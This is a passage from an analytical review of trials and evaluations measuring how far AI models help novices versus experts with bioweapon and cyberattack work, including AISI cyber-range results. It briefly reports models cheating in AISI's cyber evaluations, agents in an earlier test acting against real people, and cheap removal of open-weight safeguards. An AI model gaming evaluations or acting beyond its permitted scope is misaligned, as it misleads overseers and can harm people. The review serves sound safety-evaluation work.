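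With so few completions, one or two people can reverse the result. Three more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 9.1% against 6.6%. The successes also seem to have come from a small number of unusually capable people. Producing the virus required growing the cells first, so anyone who produced both the DNA and the virus had completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four and five did, and random assignment could easily have put a couple of them in the other group.

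The 95% interval for the ratio on the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of completion by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the protocols proved much harder for novices than their pilot tests had suggested.

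The trial is more informative about how often novices succeed than about how much AI multiplies their chances. Biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. If the AI group's true rate had been 27%, about 21 of its members would have been expected to succeed, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been about one in a million. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the groups still lies inside the interval for that ratio. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not bring a quarter of such novices through this work in eight weeks, but the models may have doubled a small chance of success.

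That second possibility matters because doubling the share of people able to carry out an attack doubles the expected number of attacks, even if that share is tiny. A trial with 77 people in a group is far too small to detect a change from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with its biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, lists what an attacker would still face, including obtaining the materials, testing the agent and releasing it. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on this path and says that studies can offer only snapshots because testing the whole path is so difficult. The trial was harder than a real attempt in that the rules forbade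 study at home and participants had only 39 sessions, a total of 156 hours or about four ordinary working weeks, while a determined person could take much longer.

The participants may also have used the models badly. In a post for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, one of the trial's leaders points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment (METR, 2026). But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells, so the data don't show that more use alone would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

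### Wrong advice or untrained hands

The disappointing result fits two explanations. The models may have given good advice that novices could not carry out, as the argument from tacit knowledge predicts, or the advice may have been bad. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, leans towards the second explanation in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, where he says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

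The original figures for the DNA task seemed to support the first explanation. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so it looked as if 44 had started with the right materials and failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models, and found that many of the "correct" requests had included wrong items alongside the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 participants used a combination that could not have worked, and four others used the right combination with an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable design, 12 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

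If all 60 people had started with a workable design and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. The real number would probably have been lower, because people who chose the wrong design may also have been less careful at the bench, in which case many of them would have failed with the right one too.

The reanalysis still weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation. If tacit knowledge had been the main barrier, one would expect novices to do well at choosing the design and badly at growing cells. Choosing the design needed no manual skill, only work on a screen with text and data, where a language model ought to be most useful. About half of those who got that far ended with something unworkable. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a mentor, although many people had assumed this would be difficult because it depends on clean technique and an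 eye for healthy cells, which mentors traditionally teach. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most.

Bad advice can't explain all the failures either, because 82% of the internet group, which had no models to mislead it, also failed at the DNA task. The models' errors help to explain why AI added nothing on that task, but they aren't evidence that the task was easy. Of the 29 people in the AI group with a workable design, 17 still failed. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so perfect advice on the DNA task alone couldn't have raised completion of the whole sequence above 18%. On this evidence, manual skill is still an obstacle, but it blocks fewer people than the headline result suggested, and some of those who failed had been given wrong instructions.

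Jia and colleagues argued that foundational laboratory skills are enough for the simplest routes to misuse. The results for growing cells give their view some support. The results for the virus give it weaker support, since more than four-fifths of each group failed at that task even though the virus was harmless and relatively simple.

### Better models without a new trial

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. They also handle vague or badly worded questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. Both changes make a new trial more likely to find a larger benefit.

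But this finding is about the models' advice, and nobody has yet published a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat such trials as still to come. Even with better answers, novices may misunderstand them, ignore them or drop the sample. The computer-based study shows that people can fail to make full use of a model's answers, since its participants often did worse than the models they consulted. The 2025 trial is therefore not evidence that current models give novices no help, nor is the reanalysis evidence that they do.

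The gap in the evidence has practical causes. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, similar to the cost of building a leading biology test for models. Staff were scarcer than money, because the work occupied a team of four for more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. The 2025 figures would then serve as a baseline. They were also valuable in themselves, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone.

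METR limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which leaves out open-weight models. Guerra's team at RAND found that several open-weight models were quite close in ability to the best closed models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial.

### Whether novices give the warning too late

A larger objection is that novices are the wrong people to watch. People with training know what to ask a model, notice when its answer is wrong and have the skill to act on it when it is right, so they should benefit from improving models before beginners do. By the time a beginner can complete the core tasks with AI, biologists who were missing only one piece of knowledge may have had it for a year or more. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards would have waited too long. Past attackers such as Ivins and the scientists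 in Aum Shinrikyo had scientific training, which gives the objection some support.

There is little direct evidence on whether novices or experts benefit from AI first. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students. This fits the objection that AI helps experts more, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience got more out of AI when growing cells, although everyone in their trial had relatively little experience. No laboratory trial seems to have measured the effect of AI on experienced biologists.

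The best reply is that there are few trained people, and a fair number of them could already make a known virus without AI. By Righetti's figures, enabling all the biologists with doctorates who can't already make one would add 120,000 people, while enabling a further 10% of STEM graduates would add two million. A large increase in the number of dangerous people would therefore have to come mostly from the less trained, and trials with novices give early warning of that increase.

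The strength of this reply depends on intent. Righetti's tenfold weighting for doctorate holders makes the 120,000 biologists count as much as 1.2 million graduates, which mostly closes the gap between the groups. But if few people have both the motive and deep expertise, as Transformer claims, the reply still mostly holds.

The objection also concerns a slightly different question from whether AI is dangerous only in skilled hands. If AI helped biologists a great deal and beginners not at all, the world would be more dangerous and the claim would still be true. Novices are the right people to test the claim on, and the 2025 trial moderately supports it for the models of that summer. The trial is a poor guide to the total danger because it would have missed any help AI was giving to people with laboratory experience.

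Some developers already assume that AI can help novices, without waiting for novices to succeed in lab trials. In a September 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment for one of its models, MCNAIR notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, and that its assessment now focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want more tests with human participants.

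Trials with experts will be harder to run. METR points out that teams of experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so a small trial could easily compare a strong group with a weak one. To avoid this, a trial could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results, as the computer-based study did with its ten novices.

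## Trials in hacking: do novices gain more than trained people?

A chatbot ought to help a beginner more in hacking than in virology, because hacking is done on a computer and the user can often type the advice straight in. Untrained people should also gain more than trained ones, who already know much of what they could learn from a chatbot. Researchers call this pattern skill-levelling and have documented it well in office work, but there is much less evidence from hacking.

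### Three attacks and 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They attempted three attack chains, each a complete simulated attack made up of a series of questions. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

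RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, according to the follow-up *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). But RAND designed the trial to study people below the level of expert attackers, so it can't show how much AI helps a professional.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and trained people, and their estimates of how much AI helped on the complete chains were generally not statistically significant.

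If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates is roughly 20 points either way, so the true gain for novices could be anything from nothing to nearly 40 points. The evidence that novices gained more than trained people is weaker still, because the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains has a margin of error of almost 30 points.

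The starting rates matter too. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raised the success rate of novices from 20% to 38% and that of technical participants from 80% to 85%. The technical group had only 20 points left to gain, and AI helped a quarter of those who would otherwise have failed. It helped slightly less than a quarter of the equivalent novices, 18 out of every 80. An easy task can therefore make AI seem to help novices more simply because skilled people have little room to improve.

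Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow, so the comparison may understate how much AI sped up any one person.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Its 38 novices got slightly further with AI-written code, and the weaker performers gained most.

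### Help in starting and help in finishing

The novices in RAND's trial gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in a chain.

Help with the first step of an attack and help with every step have very different effects on the number of finished attacks. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Making the first step certain only doubles that rate, whereas raising all ten to 60% multiplies it by about six. Substantial help with starting can therefore leave the number of completed attacks almost unchanged, which is roughly what RAND saw on the harder chains.

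Help with starting could matter more outside a trial. RAND's participants had agreed to spend up to eight hours on the problems, whereas a bored teenager at home might give up after 20 minutes. If AI keeps more beginners interested long enough to learn something, more people will eventually attempt an attack, even if the difficult steps get no easier. RAND advises companies to keep patching known flaws and to expect more persistent attackers. It also wants AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers as they improve their models' cyber abilities.

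Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the later questions were too hard for almost any novice, so a gain could have shown up only on the early ones. AI might then have helped somewhat throughout, but too little to get anyone past the later questions.

Refusals also reduced the help that people received and made them less efficient. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and one in five had to follow up three or more times. RAND's trial used models with safeguards on, while the 2025 laboratory trial in biology used models with the relevant filters switched off, so the two trials measured different things. The models in RAND's trial might have helped more without safeguards.

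Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, look more closely at what beginners do with a chatbot. They studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition, where players prove they have solved a security problem by finding text hidden in it. Participants were not randomly assigned to groups, and they rated their own expertise.

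Among people who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with neither kind of experience. Skill with AI seems to have partly made up for a lack of hacking skill. But Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by the number of security challenges people had already solved with it, so some of these "AI experts" had probably learned some hacking in the process.

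On harder challenges, novices got stuck. They gave the model too little information at the start and then spent their time refining an approach that could not work. Some repeatedly pasted in the whole problem, hoping for a better answer, but this succeeded less often than the novices' other attempts. People who knew the field could tell the model what they had noticed and suggest where to look. This fits RAND's finding that AI helps at the start but little at the end.

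People new to AI received 91% of the refusals, partly because of how they worded their requests. Safeguards may therefore hold back beginners more than experts and widen the gap that AI would otherwise narrow. This is somewhat reassuring if the concern is beginners, but only while the safeguards remain in place.

### What happens in ordinary jobs

Economists have studied whether AI narrows gaps in skill in much larger trials. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 professionals with college degrees. ChatGPT improved the quality of their work by 0.45 standard deviations and reduced the time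 they took by 0.83 standard deviations, and those who started out weaker gained more.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review both studies in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* and add their own experiment. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what had gone wrong in an imaginary business and write to the boss about it. Without AI, better-educated people scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the others. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller.

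Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Among those who had used it earlier, the gap between the education groups was 0.200. People who had relied heavily on AI and made little effort did well on the original task, but only those who had also worked hard did much better on the later questions. This fits Schneier's distinction between skill and ability, since a person could have the ability for 20 minutes while using AI without acquiring much of the skill. An attacker who can keep using the tool may not care about the difference. The difference matters more to a company deciding whether to ban an account, because a ban could remove most of what someone who depends on AI can do and much less of what an expert can do.

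AI can also narrow a gap by making the best people worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied support staff at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The weakest agents improved most. Agents in the top fifth received lower customer ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These top agents used the assistant less than others did, so blind trust in it is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

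The best-known case of AI holding back skilled people is METR's 2025 trial with programmers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, took tasks from their own software projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. The trial shows that early-2025 tools could slow down people who knew their own code very well, but it included no beginners, so it cannot show that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts.

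That result is now out of date for experienced programmers. In a follow-up with 57 developers, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for people returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both intervals Dubach reports still allow for a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, which probably makes the estimated speed-up too small. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. Future hacking trials could have the same problem if the people who benefit most from AI refuse to join a group that must work without it.

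In other settings, AI has helped stronger performers more than weaker ones. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, which made the weaker performers do 0.11 standard deviations worse and the stronger ones 0.20 better. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which reports this result, suggests that the stronger owners had the tacit knowledge to use the advice well. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of over 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained most, and a university debating competition in which the most able debaters did.

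### When AI narrows the gap

These findings may differ because untrained users can get more of a model's ability out of it on some tasks than on others. In the Argentine experiment, the model could write most of a good email from the materials supplied. But a business owner with ten pieces of plausible advice still has to choose among them and act on one, and a poor choice can cost money.

Suppose, for example, that untrained people solve 10% of a set of hacking problems alone and trained people solve 40%. A model solves 60% of them if someone directs it well, as trained people always do. Each person then tries the problems the model fails to solve, with the same chance of success as when working alone.

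| | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Untrained users get half of the model's ability | 37% | 76% | 39 points |
| Untrained users get all of it | 64% | 76% | 12 points |

The model is equally good in the last two rows, which differ only in how well untrained people can use it. The gap widens in one row and shrinks by more than half in the other. If the model solved none of the problems, the gap would not change. RAND's harder chains came close to this, since 2025 chatbots nearly always failed to get people through them.

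From the middle row, one researcher could report that the gap widened, from 30 points to 39, and another that it narrowed, because trained people went from solving four times as many problems as untrained people to solving about twice as many. Neither comparison shows how dangerous untrained people have become, which depends on how many of them can now do something harmful.

AI's effects on success and speed can also vary differently with skill. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 competition. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Their speed advantage grew with skill, from about 1.4 times across all teams that solved anything to about 4.1 times in the top 5%. AI therefore narrowed the gap between stronger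 and weaker teams in success but widened it in speed, whereas RAND tentatively found that novices gained more speed.

The company sells cybersecurity training. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been better to begin with. The ratio also had to shrink near the top, where the best human team solved all 36 problems and the best AI team solved 32. Still, the pattern is plausible, because an expert who could already break into a system may gain mainly time, which lets them attack more targets.

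Evidence from real crime is also mixed. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly helped already skilled criminals. But Anthropic says AI can now carry out steps inside a hacked network for less sophisticated attackers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026).

### Chatbots in 2025 and agents in 2026

The main limitation of RAND's trial is that participants used AI as a chatbot. They had to decide what to ask, judge the answer, run the commands and report what happened, and a novice could make a mistake at any of these steps. An agent does most of this itself. In the example above, an agent would move untrained users from the middle row towards the last one.

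RAND tested this by giving its own challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two models released after the trial had begun (Sperisen and colleagues, June 2026). It solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

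The retest used newer models and also ran them as agents, so the university competition gives a better idea of what the harness contributed. The best agent in the competition ran on a model that the human participants could also consult through a chat assistant, and it outscored all but one of the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context often held the humans back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that a newer model has since finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

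RAND's trial therefore supports the claim that AI is dangerous only in skilled hands, but only for difficult attacks with the chatbots of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about novices using agents. In the retest, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to novices, and the systems it attacked had no defenders trying to detect it or shut it out. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk people through the installation.

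## Tests of what models do without a skilled user

RAND's retest is relevant to the claim even though no novices took part, because a model that finishes a task from a plain instruction does not rely on the user's skill. A novice could in principle have got the same result by giving the same instruction. Evaluators can also repeat tests like this whenever a developer releases a new model.

Reproducing a test result in practice takes more than asking the model. Testers often have a model with its safeguards off, a working harness, a large budget and a target that nobody is guarding. A novice may have none of these. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article about using AI in cyber defence, warns that testing in synthetic environments "gives a limited understanding of real-world use". A successful test shows that the model has the skill, but not that a particular user could make use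 of it or that it would work against a particular victim. A model that fails may still be dangerous, because a skilled user might get it past the point where it got stuck.

### From single exercises to a whole attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the RAND trial, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It grades tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of 2023 could complete some apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years.

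These grades suit people better than models. A human expert can presumably do nearly all the apprentice-level tasks, but models still failed about half of them in the year models first succeeded at expert-level tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

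Each of these tasks tests one skill in isolation. An intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database and steal data from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine stages, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for it. The table gives AISI's results on this range and two others. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, and Zero Energy is a newer and better protected network.

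| Cyber range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
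| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. An increase of about a third in average progress therefore raised the number of completed attacks from zero to three, which is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic of a ten-step task.

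Mythos Preview finished roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three completed runs, so its seven failed runs averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. A few hard steps near the middle probably stopped most runs, and runs that got past them seem to have had a good chance of reaching the end. Opus 4.6 completed no attacks but got about halfway through on average, so anyone counting only completed attacks would have missed that warning.

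A half-finished attack is of very little use to a novice who can't complete it, though an expert could. Opus 4.6's results were therefore compatible with the claim that AI is dangerous only in skilled hands, at least for attacks like this one. Mythos Preview's results were incompatible with that claim, because in three runs it completed the attack without needing a skilled person.

With ten runs each, three completions against none could still be luck, since two equally able models would split three successes that way about one time in ten. The May result, six against none, is much harder to attribute to luck. Between the two results, AISI had received a later version of the same model, though Anthropic had not launched a new product. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that such versions can noticeably change its estimates.

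### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would take. It runs each model on its self-contained exercises and estimates the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. A longer task gives a model more chances to get stuck and need help that a novice couldn't give.

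In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. At the first rate the tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second nearly six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

AISI says it is unclear whether those two models are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. The estimates are based on few models, and only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. The 4.7-month estimate for the earlier trend is fairly robust, though, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

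The measurements also understate how far a user with no skill but some money could get by paying to run the model for longer. To keep models comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and recent models were still improving as they approached that limit.

### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

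Mythos Preview had attacked a weakly defended network in which AISI had planted flaws for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for at least a few months, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

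Once the harness was running, these attacks took no human expertise and little money. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the testers gave the models only an objective, which was to take over the administrator's account in the research part of the network. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

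Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach, although they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped to review the design, says the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He adds that they aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

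Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Many companies are presumably easier targets than Zero Energy, even if some are much harder. A novice who doesn't care which company is harmed could have an agent try many of them, so the danger from novices depends more on the weakest networks than on the typical one.

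AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do, since a bigger budget, a better harness or a person guiding the agent might have improved the results. AISI also ran the test with the internet off. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests in the summer after agents in an earlier evaluation acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But the test is a poor lower limit for a novice's chance of breaking into an actual company, because of the missing security team and the accidental head start.

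Safeguards are another obstacle for the novice. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that people must pass a separate check to use its cyber functions. But this protection may not last long. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, but AISI says its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

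Sceptics fairly point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses this argument. Completing a simulated attack is evidently far from causing a disaster, but the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show why. If the reason was mainly GPT-5.5's safeguards, an open-weight model of the same ability would be more dangerous, but if it was mainly defenders or a shortage of people who wanted to try, such a model might be only slightly more dangerous.

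### Questions that virologists find hard

A language model can't do laboratory work from a chat window, so most biology tests consist of questions. The best known may be the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers laboratory methods and how to diagnose failed experiments, which is practical knowledge often called tacit. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

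The company Reflection published recent scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the current version. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. Human experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

Experts can know much more than a fifth of virology and still score that low, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others. That person will get about 21% of the questions right, while someone who judges 91% of the statements correctly will get about 57% right. The strict marking could therefore turn a 14-point gap in knowledge into a 36-point gap in score. The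 models would still be ahead, but their lead in knowledge would be smaller than their lead in score.

More importantly, the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in a virologist's vocabulary. A novice at the bench has to do all this before a model can help, and then has to carry out the advice. Reflection therefore warns that the test doesn't measure laboratory success or how much a model improves its user's performance, and doesn't directly measure a model's willingness to help with harm.

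Reflection also ran a small trial that shows how wide this gap can be. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use Beam and ten could use Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Both models had more than doubled the virologists' score on the virology questions, with Kimi K3 scoring 50.5%. An expert marked the plans, and nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero.

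But one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. If one beginner in ten can get much further than the rest, the average is a poor measure of the danger, because large-scale harm would need only a few such people. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial was too small to establish that and had no comparison group working without AI.

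AISI got a more positive result with a different task, writing a protocol for a virology procedure. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). As with the odds ratio in Zhang and colleagues' study, this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. AISI checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to validate its marking, which makes its feasibility ratings more reliable, but the non-experts only had to write protocols, not carry them out.

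### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The longest exercise in AISI's self-contained set would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed the six longest exercises in every attempt, even with the limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Researchers call such a test saturated, because a model that can barely manage a 12-hour task and one that could work unaided for a week would both score close to 100%.

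METR, which makes similar estimates for software tasks, has the same problem and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. Part of the difficulty is that there are few long tasks. A model that would fail a third of all 12-hour hacking tasks still has a 9% chance of passing six chosen at random, so a perfect score on six is weak evidence of high reliability. Shortcuts can also inflate scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

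Biology tests have lost some of their usefulness even though models score well below 100%. Another SecureBio test that Reflection used covers work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 models beat the experts' reference score of 31%, and the top five scored within one percentage point of one another. Once every model has beaten the experts, comparing models with experts can't show the next change that would matter, such as a model becoming able to guide a beginner through a whole procedure.

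A saturated test therefore cannot help spot the next capability threshold. Models can keep improving while the score stays the same, and they may cross the threshold before anyone has built a test that could show it. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. Progress in 2026 still outran AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Zero Energy now separates the two Astra models only by time and cost. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and will start some runs outside the network.

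Tests with a wider spread of difficulty stay useful for longer and give more warning of new abilities. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol zero, which made the newer model's ability seem entirely new. The results on Irregular's challenges showed that GPT-5.6 Sol already had part of that ability.

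## Danger thresholds set by developers, and how much warning they gave

OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines these levels and sets out what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards become compulsory. The levels are company policy, and the actual danger may begin at a different point. Anthropic has set similar thresholds. Both companies include the user's skill in most of their definitions, so a threshold about novices is in effect an estimate of when AI stops being dangerous only in skilled hands.

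### Whose ability each level describes

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 ("CB" stands for "chemical and biological") come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it last revised on this point in May 2026.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Who is using it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give meaningful help with making a known biological or chemical threat | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
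| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one by itself through connected equipment | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second |
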